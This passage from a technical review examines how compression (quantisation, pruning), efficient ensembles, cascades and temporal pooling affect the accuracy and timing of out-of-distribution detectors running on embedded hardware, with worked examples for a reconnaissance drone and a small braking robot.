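4. Prune that version as far as the AUROC allows.

The search runs separately for a 16-bit version for the GPU and an 8-bit version for the CPU. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated it on the optical-flow detector from Feng and colleagues, with artificial rain and snow as the novel conditions. It cut running time by 20% on the GPU and 28% on the CPU, with AUROC within 5% of the original. For the brightness detector, they report saving 38% with AUROC 1% lower.

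The optical-flow savings are modest for a network that lost several layers, probably because the search removed later layers, while most of the arithmetic is in the first layers, which process the largest feature maps. On Scaleout's drone, a 28% saving would not be enough to fit a detector that needed much more than the 3 ms left in each frame.

A drop in loss, normally a good sign, could also be misleading. At 90% sparsity, the optical-flow detector's loss fell, but so did its AUROC, because the encoder had nearly every weight at zero and gave almost every image the same low score. Some of the smallest 8-bit students also beat larger ones, so a developer can't assume that a version between two good ones will be good.

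The novel conditions in these tests were all changes in light or weather, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a compressed detector would still detect a new type of vehicle. The search also requires novel images at design time.

### Post-hoc scores after quantisation

Bouguerra and colleagues ran the largest comparison of post-hoc scores before and after quantisation. They tested six scores, including maximum softmax and energy, on ten networks that classify a photograph by comparing it with written class names. They tried 16 quantisation methods with weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits.

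When 8-bit quantisation reduced accuracy by less than 2%, the AUROC usually rose or fell by less than 4%. For one network, based on ConvNeXt, it rose by as much as 18% with some methods. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding obscured fine textures that had made the network overconfident on novel images, so it relied on broader shapes.

Those results leave out the conversions that failed. The simplest method reduced accuracy by more than 5% in 62% of tests. With some methods, the AUROC of one network fell by 10% at 8 bits and by 25% with 4-bit weights.

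Among the networks that were quantised successfully, which are the ones a developer would consider flying, accuracy barely changed while AUROC rose in some and fell in others. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a drop in AUROC. Across all the tests, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.994, which seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues. But that figure pools about 466,000 evaluations, including those of networks that quantisation had ruined.

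The test conditions also differed from those on a drone. The researchers simulated the rounding on data-centre cards, left the last layer of each network unquantised and tested networks far larger than YOLOv8n. They did not test the Mahalanobis distance, which rounding might affect most.

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested this on text instead of images. With LLaMA-7B, a language model, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance barely changed at 16 bits but fell from 0.991 at 32 bits to 0.955 at 8 bits. The share of wrongly ranked pairs, each made up of one familiar and one novel input, therefore rose from 0.9% to 4.5%. The AUROC of maximum softmax fell from 0.905 to 0.874. These results give developers who want to use feature distances on board a reason to test them separately.

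In *Extracting Usable Predictions from Quantized Networks through Uncertainty Quantification for OOD Detection*, Singhal and Srinivasan (2024) combined 8-bit classifiers with Monte Carlo dropout. One network rejected 23 images, 15 of which it would have misclassified. They used only 100 familiar test images and did not run the same check on the unquantised network, so the effect of quantisation remains unknown.

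Quantisation may also cause more mistakes for the novelty detector to catch. *Recti-Q* (2026), a study of perception for small robots, found that 4-bit weights hardly changed accuracy on familiar images but lowered it under new conditions. One small vision transformer lost over four percentage points on sketches. Bouguerra and colleagues found that 8-bit networks also did worse than the originals when the style of the images changed, but did better on noise and blur. *Recti-Q*, by contrast, reports a substantial drop in accuracy on corrupted images at 4 bits.

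### Pruned classifiers

Classifiers seem to withstand pruning better than the brightness detector did. Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues applied eight pruning methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (2022). Every method except Edge-popup roughly maintained the AUROC on images of house numbers and CIFAR-100 when maximum softmax was the score.

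Bansal and colleagues attribute their sharp drop to unstructured pruning, but most of the methods that Ayle and colleagues tried were also unstructured. The results may differ because most of those methods train the network during or after pruning, or because of the VAE itself.

Pruning can improve novelty detection. *DICE* (2021) reports significant gains from ignoring the less important weights in networks that have more weights than they need. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues explain such gains in *Average of Pruning* (2023). They argue that a large network learns to use many weak features that familiar and novel images share, which raises accuracy slightly but makes novel images look more familiar. When they widened a network, its accuracy rose steadily while its detection performance (AUROC) first rose and then fell.

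In the same paper, novelty detection varied much more between training runs than classification accuracy did, which is a reason to distrust any single result. The ResNet-18 networks classified 94.98% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, give or take 0.11 points, while their FPR95 with the energy score was 35.2%, give or take 3.4 points. Small random changes to a finished network's weights also made the AUROC swing sharply. Quantisation changes nearly every weight slightly, so it could cause similar swings, although Cheng and colleagues did not test that. Averaging the weights over the last part of training made the AUROC steadier without adding to the running time.

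### Changes that overall accuracy hides

Researchers knew early on that a compressed network could keep its accuracy and still behave differently. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 for each level of pruning and compared their most common answers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with those of uncompressed networks, which were 76.68% accurate:

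| Version | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Some of these changes are noise. The significance test would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, so the 58 it flagged for the 16-bit version suggest almost no real effect. The 16-bit version also changed the network's answer on about 2,000 images, so 8-bit quantisation added few more. Heavy pruning did much more damage than the four-point drop in accuracy suggests, mainly to a small group of classes.

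The affected images were often hard to classify. People who examined a sample judged that 44% of the affected images required distinguishing closely related classes, compared with 9% of the other images. On a military platform, those classes might be two similar types of armoured vehicle. Hooker and colleagues did not test novelty detection, but a detector that relies on the compressed network's features could lose those distinctions too. A network with few classes may suffer less, since at most two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes changed significantly.

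A developer can look for such changes without labelled images. Kotla and Gomez (2026) ran breast X-rays through four classifiers before and after 8-bit quantisation and compared the two sets of class probabilities for each image (*Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*). ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 66.5% after quantisation. Its 8-bit version was right on only 30% of the images where the two sets of probabilities differed most, which made up about a tenth of the total.

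The original network was right about 70% of the time on those images. There were only two classes, benign and malignant, so the two figures imply that quantisation had flipped nearly all of those labels. Counting changed labels might therefore have worked almost as well. Either check needs both versions of the network, so it is better run on a workstation before the flight, where developers can use unlabelled video from the field.

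### Resetting the threshold and repeating the tests

A threshold chosen for the original network can fail even when compression leaves the AUROC untouched. Suppose compression shifts all the invented novelty scores from the first section by the same amount, while the threshold stays at 50:

| Change in every score | Familiar frames flagged | Novel frames accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.89 |
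| Up by 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.89 |
| Down by 15 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.89 |

An upward shift soon becomes obvious because the crew gets more false alarms. A downward shift is worse because the detector misses more novel objects while the number of false alarms stays the same.

Compression can shift the scores even when a network keeps its accuracy. In 8-bit networks that did so, Bouguerra and colleagues found that the gap between the average familiar and novel scores widened from 1.29 to 1.53. That should help detection, but a threshold set before compression may no longer be right.

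Before resetting the threshold, the developer should run familiar images through the compressed network and recalculate everything the detector stores, such as class averages, covariances, nearest-neighbour examples and ReAct's cap. Any rescaling of the logits also has to happen before the reset, because it changes every softmax and energy score. Bouguerra and colleagues found that rescaling greatly improved the match between confidence and accuracy after quantisation.

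Setting the new threshold requires only familiar images, preferably ones not used in training or in choosing the quantisation range. Resetting it restores the intended false-alarm rate but doesn't show how many novel objects the detector now misses. Measuring those misses requires images of novel objects, including some that closely resemble the known classes. The developer should also repeat the accuracy tests for each class and in conditions such as snow and haze.

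These measurements are best included when choosing what to compress and by how much. Pruning changes the activations that a novelty detector uses, so Poyatos, Molina and colleagues (*Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning*, 2023) search for pruning patterns that balance accuracy, size and novelty detection. Nedelcu and Florea (*An Open MCU-Embedded Platform for Real-Time Onboard Vision on Resource-Constrained UAV Systems*, 2026) chose a person detector for a small drone by comparing YOLO variants after 8-bit quantisation, and found that some that had performed well in training were unsuitable.

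The tests should use the exact network file and processor that will fly, because different processors may round numbers or combine operations differently, as the GPU and the fixed-function accelerator on an Orin NX may, for example. Each retrained network that Scaleout sends to its drones would also need its own threshold.

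## Can the expensive methods be approximated, or run less often?

Compression makes each pass through the network less demanding, but ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout still need several passes per frame. A developer can look for a substitute that gives a similar score using less memory or time, or run the original check on only some frames. Some substitutes save memory but little time, and those that save time usually require retraining the recognition network. Checking fewer frames lowers the average load, but each checked frame takes as long as before.

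### Ensembles that share weights

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all members of an ensemble one common set of weights and let each member adjust it slightly. In each layer, the weights of member i are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

Here W is the shared matrix, rᵢ and sᵢ are two lists of numbers that belong to member i, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, but a member's two lists hold 1,024 numbers in total. A four-member ResNet-32 ensemble of this kind needs 10% more parameters than a single network, while an ordinary ensemble of four needs 300% more.

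*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) explains that the computer can multiply the layer's inputs by one list and its outputs by the other, so it never has to build the separate matrices. The software puts M copies of the image into one batch, applies a different member's lists to each copy and calls the network once. Wen and colleagues therefore say this adds almost no computation.

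That description is correct about the number of calls but not about the amount of arithmetic. Multiplying each copy by a different member's list gives the copies different values, so the processor has to multiply every copy by W. Five members therefore need five times the multiplications of one network. Batching does let the processor read the weights from memory once instead of five times, but each read of YOLOv8n's 10.7 MB takes only about 0.16 ms at the original Orin Nano's 68 GB/s. Five members would save about 0.6 ms of their 150 ms.

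As with an ordinary ensemble, batching saves time only if the processor has idle capacity, and Wen and colleagues limit their claim to hardware that can make full use of large batches. In Klein's timings of LeNet-5 on a Cortex-A76, a batch of eight images took only 1.5 times as long as a single image. YOLOv8n does far more work per image, so it would probably use up the idle capacity with fewer images.

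*Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) shares even more of the network. It duplicates only the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network and hold about 1% of a ResNet-32's parameters. Ahmed and colleagues claim the same latency as a single network, but this method also repeats the image M times in a batch. For chips that can't process batches, they describe a version that runs M passes in sequence.

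Deployment software usually speeds up a network by merging each normalisation layer into the convolution before it. If every member has its own normalisation, merging would create a full set of weights for each member and undo the memory saving.

The members may also be too alike to be useful. With 15 members, ResNet-56's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 72.6% to 72.8%, and RepVGG-A1's fell from 76.4% to 75.2%. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary ensemble gained more than three points on the same images. Ahmed and colleagues report that novel images raise the entropy of the members' predictions more than they do with an ordinary ensemble. A larger average rise doesn't show how often familiar and novel scores overlap, which is what AUROC measures.

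### One backbone with several output layers

Sharing the entire backbone saves arithmetic because the computer runs it only once. Klein tested repulsive last-layer ensembles, in which ten output layers use the same features, and found that they added 2.7% to the arithmetic of LeNet-5. On the Cortex-A76, a batch of 128 images took 3.0 ms, 16% longer than with the ordinary network.

Output layers that learn from the same features tend to agree everywhere, including on novel images. Training therefore penalises similar predictions on extra images from outside the training set, such as patches cut from pictures. For output layers i and j, one measure of similarity is

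k = exp(−‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖ / ν)

where fᵢ and fⱼ are their predictions on the extra images and ν sets the scale. The value is 1 if the predictions are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Ordinary training keeps the layers in agreement on familiar images.

The developer has to choose the extra images and the strength of the penalty carefully. If the penalty also acts on familiar images, the output layers start to disagree about known targets. The method also shares the main weakness of last-layer dropout, which is its dependence on the features of a single backbone.

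### Networks that keep track of distance

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends mainly on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, so it can be confident about an unfamiliar vehicle that lies far from every boundary, even if the vehicle is also far from all the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, a single-pass network whose confidence also depends on distance from the training data. A later paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that the two distances are equally important.

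SNGP first limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, a technique called spectral normalisation. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for two images differ by at most half as much as the images themselves, at least half of the original difference survives the block, so two different images can't end up with identical features. The guarantee weakens with each block, and after the eight blocks in ResNet-18 it covers only 0.4% of the original difference.

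SNGP also replaces the output layer with one that gives each logit a variance v, which grows with distance from the training data. A common shortcut then divides every logit by √(1 + πv/8) before the softmax. With logits of 5, 1 and 0, confidence falls from 97.6% at v = 0 to 69% at v = 20. For 1,024 features, calculating the variance takes about a million multiplications, less than 0.1% of the number in a ResNet-18 pass. In the 2020 paper, the measured running time increased only slightly.

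Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) also uses spectral normalisation but keeps the ordinary output layer. After training, it fits a bell-shaped density to the features of each class, then flags images whose features fall where the density is low. With three classes and 512 features, scoring an image takes about 0.8 million multiplications.

Klein reproduces a comparison from a paper he contributed to. The networks learned from Dirty-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that includes deliberately ambiguous ones:

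| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, clear digits against novel images | AUROC, ambiguous digits against novel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.0% | 0.977 | 0.761 |
| SNGP | 83.5% | 0.947 | 0.739 |
| DDU | 80.0% | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Last-layer ensemble, with image patches | 83.5% | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Five-member ensemble | 83.3% | 0.990 | 0.939 |

The last column resembles the task of telling a blurred but known vehicle from an unknown one. DDU performed best on it, using a single pass, and the last-layer ensemble also beat five separate networks. SNGP was worse than the ordinary network at detecting novel images, so sensitivity to distance does not guarantee a better detector.

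Results on small grey digits may not carry over to aerial video. DDU's score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, which was barely better than chance on near novelty in the ImageNet tests of *OpenOOD v1.5*. Spectral normalisation might improve on that, but a developer would have to retrain the recognition network to find out. DDU also needs a list of features for each object, so it suits a separate classifier better than YOLOv8.

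### Distilling the disagreement

Distillation can train one network to imitate an ensemble, so that only that network has to run onboard. If the network learns only the average prediction, it doesn't capture how much the ensemble's members disagree.

The student can learn the spread of the predictions instead. *FoMo X* (2026) does this with Monte Carlo dropout, for an outlier detector that is not a vision network. For each training input, the software runs the detector repeatedly with dropout and calculates u, the standard deviation of the answers. It then trains a small extra output to predict ln(u + ε), where the small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. After training, a single pass gives both the answer and an estimate of its spread.

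The extra output, like any distilled network, may be unreliable on novel images if it was trained only on familiar ones, so the developer needs unusual images for this step too.

Even a model that perfectly imitated Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble would detect novelty no better than the method it copied. In the image tests by Galil, Yang and their colleagues, neither method did much better than single-pass scores, which need less compute.

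### Chips that supply the randomness

Some experimental chips use physical noise to run random-sampling networks. Ahmed and colleagues cite designs in which magnetic components switch at random to decide which units to drop. They also store each weight as a single bit, which cuts memory by a factor of 32. The network still needs repeated passes, so the chip also has to perform them very efficiently.

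Klein describes a prototype that calculates with light. It stores weights as the transparency of small cells, and the brightness of its light source fluctuates randomly. Different wavelengths carry independent fluctuations, so several random samples can pass through the chip at once. For an average of n photons, the variance is

variance = n + n² / 10.64

A pulse of 100 photons therefore has a standard deviation of about 32. Ten independent pulses of 10 photons carry the same total, but their combined standard deviation is about 14. The developer can set the amount of randomness separately from the signal by choosing between a few strong pulses and many weak ones.

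The cells change transparency too slowly to set new random weights for each pass, so the randomness has to be applied to the values passing between layers. The prototype is also far from being able to run YOLOv8n on a drone, because it has few weight cells and optical components take up more space than electronic ones.

### Checking every thirtieth frame

The simplest schedule runs the full ensemble at fixed intervals. On Scaleout's drone, the recognition network already provides the first of the ensemble's five passes, and the other four take an estimated 120 ms. Running those four once a second, on every 30th frame, adds an average of only 4 ms per frame.

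The average does not show the interruption in steering while the GPU runs the extra passes. Three or four new frames arrive and wait, and the drone flies 2.4 m without a new target position. The software could instead spread the work over the roughly 3 ms left in each frame. Even if tracking and steering needed none of that time, the check would take 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds, and the drone would fly 27 m before the result arrived.

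Checking at fixed intervals can also miss objects that are visible only briefly. If a vehicle appears for ten frames, a check on every 30th frame has a one-in-three chance of including it.

### Calling the expensive check when the cheap one is unsure

A cascade runs a cheap score on every frame and the expensive check only on doubtful ones:

average time = c + p × C

Here c is the time for recognition and the cheap score, C is the extra time for the expensive check, and p is the share of frames that need it. With c = 30 ms and C = 120 ms, the averages are:

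| Share of frames checked | Average time | Power to process every frame | Average time if the module were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 ms | 16 W | 18 ms |
| 50% | 90 ms | 41 W | 45 ms |
| 100% | 150 ms | 67 W | 75 ms |

The current module can't keep up with a frame every 33 ms if it runs the expensive method on even 5% of frames. A module twice as fast, as NVIDIA claims the Orin Nano 2 will be, could keep up on average, but each doubtful frame would still take 75 ms.

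The share p also varies. When a drone flies into smoke or snow, most frames may look doubtful at once, so the load peaks when quick answers matter most. At p = 50%, the current module would fall 57 ms further behind with each frame, or 1.7 seconds behind after one second of video. An enemy who learned this could try to overload the computer with smoke. The software therefore needs a limit on slow checks per second, and it could treat reaching that limit as a warning.

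*Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) examines which inputs should get the second check. Cascades built for accuracy send on every input with low confidence. But for a yes-or-no decision such as flagging an image, the second check matters most when the first score is close to the threshold. An image that scores far above the threshold is probably novel, and more computation is unlikely to change the decision.

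In the invented example from the first section, the threshold was 50. A window from 40 to 60 would send three of the 20 frames to the second check: the familiar frame at 41 and the novel ones at 47 and 55. The check could correct the missed frame at 47. The novel frame at 25 and the familiar one at 72 fall outside the window, so the cascade would not correct the first score's errors that are farthest from the threshold.

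Xia and Bouganis tested the idea with two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, using a window that held 20% of familiar images. The task was to reject wrong answers on known classes. The last column gives the share of images the system could accept while keeping errors among them to 5%:

| System | Multiplications per image | Time on a server CPU | Images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 4.1 billion | 39.7 ms | 54.2% |
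| Two networks | 8.2 billion | 84.2 ms | 57.5% |
| Cascade of the two | 4.9 billion | 50.6 ms | 57.0% |
| Packed Ensemble | 9.3 billion | 67.6 ms | 53.7% |

The cascade kept most of the benefit and took about a quarter longer than a single network. The Packed Ensemble, which fits several smaller networks into one, took longer than the cascade and accepted slightly fewer images than the single network.

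When Xia and Bouganis tested novelty detection on equal numbers of familiar and novel images, some cascades slowed down. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images lies at the edge of their range of scores, where novel images can be common, so many novel images fell inside the window that triggers a second check. Recalculating the window from the incoming images restored the speed. On a drone, this would limit the load in snow, but some frames that would previously have had a second check would no longer get one.

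In their results, combining two EfficientNets or MobileNets in an ensemble reliably reduced novelty errors, while using one larger network instead sometimes did not. At least for these designs, this is evidence against the view of Abe and colleagues that a more accurate single network brings the same benefit as an ensemble.

### Early exits and the opposite order

A network can also have outputs at several depths, so that it can stop early on easy inputs. Xia and Bouganis applied their window to MSDNet, a classifier of this type. This improved its rejection of wrong answers and took less computation than always running to the later exit. Early exits can take less computation than one full pass, but the outputs share their first layers and so may make the same mistakes. They would also help an object detector less, because it needs its later layers to find and classify the targets.

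*Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) uses a cascade in the opposite order to recognise human activities. If a quick test flags an input as strange, the software rejects it. The remaining inputs go through 100 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. This can catch novel inputs that the quick tests wrongly rate as clearly familiar, but familiar inputs take the most computation. At 30 ms a pass, 100 passes would take three seconds, so a drone could not use this order for ordinary video.

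### Splitting the work between the drone and a server

*EARLIN* (Nimi, Arefeen and colleagues, 2021) puts a small novelty detector on the device and the full classifier on a server. The device runs only the first few layers of the classifier, keeps the half of the feature maps that vary most and shrinks them. The novelty score is the distance between these shrunken maps and their average for familiar images. The whole detector takes up 55 to 256 KB.

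If an image looks familiar, the device sends it to the server. Otherwise it reports the image as novel and moves on. The average delay is

T = device + (link + server) × share of images sent

In the prototype, the device took 32.8 ms, the link 186.5 ms and the server 47.8 ms. The device was a PC without a GPU, so the 32.8 ms figure does not apply to a Jetson. With the detection rates for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the formula gives an average of 255 ms when every image is familiar and 50 ms when every image is novel. The load therefore falls as more images are novel, unlike in a cascade that sends doubtful images on.

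A familiar image sent to the server takes 267 ms in all, and a drone at 20 m/s flies 5.3 m in that time. If jamming cuts the link, the device can still flag novel images, but it can't classify the familiar ones. A drone that must work without a link could run the small detector before its own recognition network.

The detector caught 92.6% to 99.3% of novel images while accepting 95% of familiar ones. The novel images came from general photo collections and were shrunk to CIFAR's small size, which can leave traces that early layers pick up. Early layers respond mainly to edges, textures and colours, so they are better suited to detecting fog than a new type of tank.

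Another way to divide the work is to treat each decision to trust the small network as a statistical test. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) does this to control the share of reliable answers among those that stay on the device. The method works on batches of inputs, but a drone has to decide frame by frame.

### Pooling evidence over time

Instead of running more passes on one frame, a detector can combine cheap scores from several frames. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, an earlier paper on their emergency-braking simulation, turned each novelty score into a p-value. This is the share of a set of familiar images that score at least as high as the new one. They combined the p-values with a martingale, a running total that should not tend to grow while the frames stay familiar:

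M = Πᵢ ε × pᵢ^(ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71, and a p-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5. Ten frames at 0.04 multiply it by about 9,500. Cai and Koutsoukos average the formula over all values of ε between 0 and 1, so they don't have to choose one. If familiar frames were independent, the total would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

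A cumulative-sum test then looks for evidence that lasts:

new sum = max(0, old sum + evidence − δ)

The evidence is the logarithm of M for the latest frame, and δ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose familiar frames give evidence of 2, strange frames give 10, and δ is 6. The sum stays at zero during familiar frames and rises by 4 with each strange one. If the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 20, it sounds on the sixth strange frame in a row. A vehicle visible for only three frames raises the sum to 12, which doesn't trigger the alarm, and the sum then falls back to zero as familiar frames return.

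Cai and Koutsoukos used the cumulative sum with a VAE and a plain sliding window with deep SVDD, the network without a decoder. These are the sliding-window results with the fewest false alarms, at 20 frames a second:

| Frames in the window | False alarms in 108 familiar runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20.9 frames (1.04 s) |
| 10 | 0 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
| 20 | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

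The longer windows raised the alarm sooner, probably because they separated rain from ordinary variation more clearly. The rain also grew heavier gradually, so part of each delay is due to the weather.

Pooling over time adds almost no computation per frame. On a desktop graphics card, the SVDD detector took about 2.2 ms regardless of window length. The VAE detector used several reconstructions of the same frame, which took 19 ms for five and 75 ms for 20. Twenty reconstructions therefore take longer than the 50 ms between frames, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe their methods as running well within that interval.

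Using a window of frames delays detection. Collecting 16 frames at 30 a second takes 0.53 seconds, during which a drone at 20 m/s flies about 11 m and a missile at 250 m/s flies 133 m. The drone in the earlier example needed 22 m to abort when it waited for three flagged frames. With a detection delay of 50 ms, a 16-frame window and one second to swerve, it needs about 32 m. A strong signal can set off the alarm before the window is full, but a developer can't count on that.

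### Why neighbouring frames are weak evidence

If an unusual shadow on a known truck raises the novelty score in one frame, it will probably raise it in the next ten as well, and the martingale would count that one shadow ten times. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that on such video the total would keep growing even over familiar scenes, so they limit it to a sliding window. The 1% guarantee no longer holds, so the developer has to set the threshold by testing on familiar video.

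Correlation between frames can greatly reduce the information gained by averaging their scores. If the correlation between the scores of neighbouring frames is 0.9 and fades steadily as frames get further apart in time, the average of 16 scores is only as precise as the average of 1.6 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of 16 scores is as precise as the average of 5.8 independent ones.

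Using only every tenth frame would make the evidence more independent, but collecting 16 of them would take 5.3 seconds, during which the drone would fly 107 m. That may be fast enough to notice a change in the weather, but it is far too slow to detect an object in the drone's path.

### Slow changes and brief appearances

The best schedule therefore depends on how long the novelty lasts:

| Schedule | Snow that thickens over minutes | Unfamiliar vehicle in view for ten frames |
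|---|---|---|
| Full check on every 30th frame | Examines it once a second | Has a one-in-three chance of examining it, and only once |
| Full check when the cheap score is doubtful | Can catch it, but may overload the computer | Misses it if the cheap score is clearly familiar |
| Average over 16 frames | Can catch it about half a second after the scores shift | Dilutes it with at least six ordinary frames |
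| Cumulative sum | Can catch a small shift that lasts | Misses it if it disappears before the sum reaches the threshold |

A detector that adapts to recent video can miss slow changes. If it compares each frame with the previous minute of video, gradually thickening snow becomes part of the baseline and never stands out. The baseline therefore has to come from the training data, or at least from familiar video recorded before the flight.

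The tracker can help when a vehicle appears only briefly. It already links the boxes that belong to one vehicle, so the software can pool scores for each vehicle instead of for the whole scene. Ten frames of an unfamiliar vehicle then give ten scores that aren't mixed with scores from ordinary frames. However, the ten frames still show nearly the same picture unless the drone's angle or distance changes, and an object without a box gets no scores.

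## How is an on-board detector shown to be fast and reliable enough?

A benchmark score does not depend on how long the detector takes to flag a novel image, and an average running time hides the slow cases. On a moving platform, a correct flag is useless if it arrives too late for the platform to turn away. The detector can also delay the recognition network when the two share a processor. A convincing test therefore has to run the detector on the platform's actual computer, with every other task running and preferably with the flag connected to the brakes. Few researchers have done this, and the published examples use very small robots.

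### Worst-case response time

A program's execution time is the time it spends running. Its response time is the time from when the camera takes a frame to when the result is available, including any wait for the processor. The worst-case response time is the longest possible in the conditions the platform has to handle.

Suppose a detector responds in 2 ms on 99% of frames and in 60 ms on the rest. Its average of 2.6 ms would fit into the roughly 3 ms that Scaleout's drone has left in each frame, but at 30 frames a second the detector would produce a late result about every three seconds.

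Much of the delay can come from other tasks. If a GPU finishes each job before it starts the next, the worst case is

response time = longest wait for the GPU + longest execution time

If a 3 ms check has to wait for a 30 ms recognition pass that has just started, it takes 33 ms to respond. An ordinary operating system may also interrupt the check at any point to run another task, such as video encoding. A real-time system limits these delays.

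Heat lengthens both terms, because a module that exceeds its thermal limit slows all its work. Shared memory can also add delay, because the CPU and GPU of a Jetson compete for it, and if programs need more than it holds, the system moves data to slower swap space and back. Middleware, the software that carries images and commands between programs, can add time for copying and queueing.

Even when a program runs alone, its run time can vary widely. In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) timed a lane-following program on a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory. It took 40 ms on average and 134 ms at worst.

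A test can find only the longest time that any tested frame took. If 1,000 independent frames produce no late result, the true rate of late results could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about one every 11 seconds at 30 frames a second.

### A robot that sometimes braked too late

Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, connected a novelty detector to a robot's brakes. They used a Duckiebot, a small robot that drives around a model town, controlled by a Raspberry Pi 3B+. Conventional image processing kept it in its lane, while the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) scored the camera images for novelty. They trained the VAE on 2,350 real driving scenes and about 620 images of the test track. They defined a clear lane as familiar and a blocked lane as novel.

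In each run, the robot drove towards one of four obstacles, starting 70 cm away. A single score above the threshold stopped the wheels. The robot stopped before hitting the obstacle in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%). With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

In all 40 runs, at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle scored above the threshold, so a test on recorded images would have shown the detector finding all five obstacles every time. In the runs that ended in a collision, that score was ready only after the impact.

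The median execution time was 0.54 seconds, so the detector could examine only about one frame in 16. An obstacle that came into view just after a check had started had to wait for that check to finish and for the next one to run. Two median checks take 1.08 seconds, but the last two before each collision took longer:

| Collision | Second-to-last check | Last check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 s | 1.33 s | 2.53 s |
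| 2 | 0.72 s | 0.85 s | 1.57 s |
| 3 | 0.89 s | 0.83 s | 1.72 s |
| 4 | 0.66 s | 0.62 s | 1.29 s |
| 5 | 0.75 s | 1.07 s | 1.82 s |

The robot's programs communicated through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common middleware. Yuhas and colleagues found that passing images and commands through ROS accounted for a negligible share of the delay. They suspected the underlying Linux system, because it gave no real-time guarantees. They did not repeat the test with a real-time version of Linux, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

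The 87.5% figure also gives little information about false alarms. The threshold was the 80th percentile of familiar scores, so one familiar image in five would exceed it. Every run had an obstacle, so the results don't show how often the robot would have stopped on a clear road. In simulations based on the recorded scores, a lower threshold stopped the robot farther from the obstacle but caused more unnecessary stops.

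### Searching for a faster detector

The same group then looked for ways to make such detectors faster without losing much accuracy. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) start with a required AUROC and response time, then use a genetic algorithm to search for the best way to prepare the images. The algorithm tries a few combinations of settings, keeps and mixes the better ones, and changes some at random. The settings include image size, the resizing method and whether the images are in colour or grey. For a detector based on optical flow, they include the number of successive flow maps.

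The algorithm searches small, medium and large images separately, so that it keeps fast candidates even if larger images give better accuracy. It ranks candidates by the harmonic mean of their AUROCs for different conditions, which penalises a detector that works for only one of them. For example, with colour images of 26 × 26 pixels, one detector had an AUROC of 0.82 for unusual brightness but 0.5, no better than chance, for rain. Its harmonic mean was 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.66.

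The developer quantises the best candidates, arranges them as ROS programs in several ways, and times each arrangement on the intended computer. If none is fast enough, the developer adjusts the candidates and tries again.

Yuhas and colleagues applied the method to two VAE detectors on a Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4. It cut the response time of a brightness and rain detector by 37.5% but lowered its AUROC by 3.5%. For an optical-flow detector, it cut the response time by 51.2% and lowered the AUROC by 0.7%.

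Some attempted optimizations made the detectors slower. On the Jetson's GPU, the 16-bit version of the brightness and rain detector usually took longer than the 32-bit one, probably because converting the numbers took time. Splitting that detector into a chain of ROS programs, so that it could work on several frames at once, also lengthened its response time and did not increase the number of frames it processed per second. The researchers suspected that the programs were waiting for data to move in and out of swap space. The middleware layout affected speed here, although message passing had taken negligible time on the earlier robot.

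The Jetson could run the smallest 8-bit optical-flow detector at 40 frames a second, but only when no other task was using the processor. The novel conditions were limited to artificial rain, snow and lighting changes, so the accuracy figures don't cover unfamiliar objects.

### When the detector slows the network it guards

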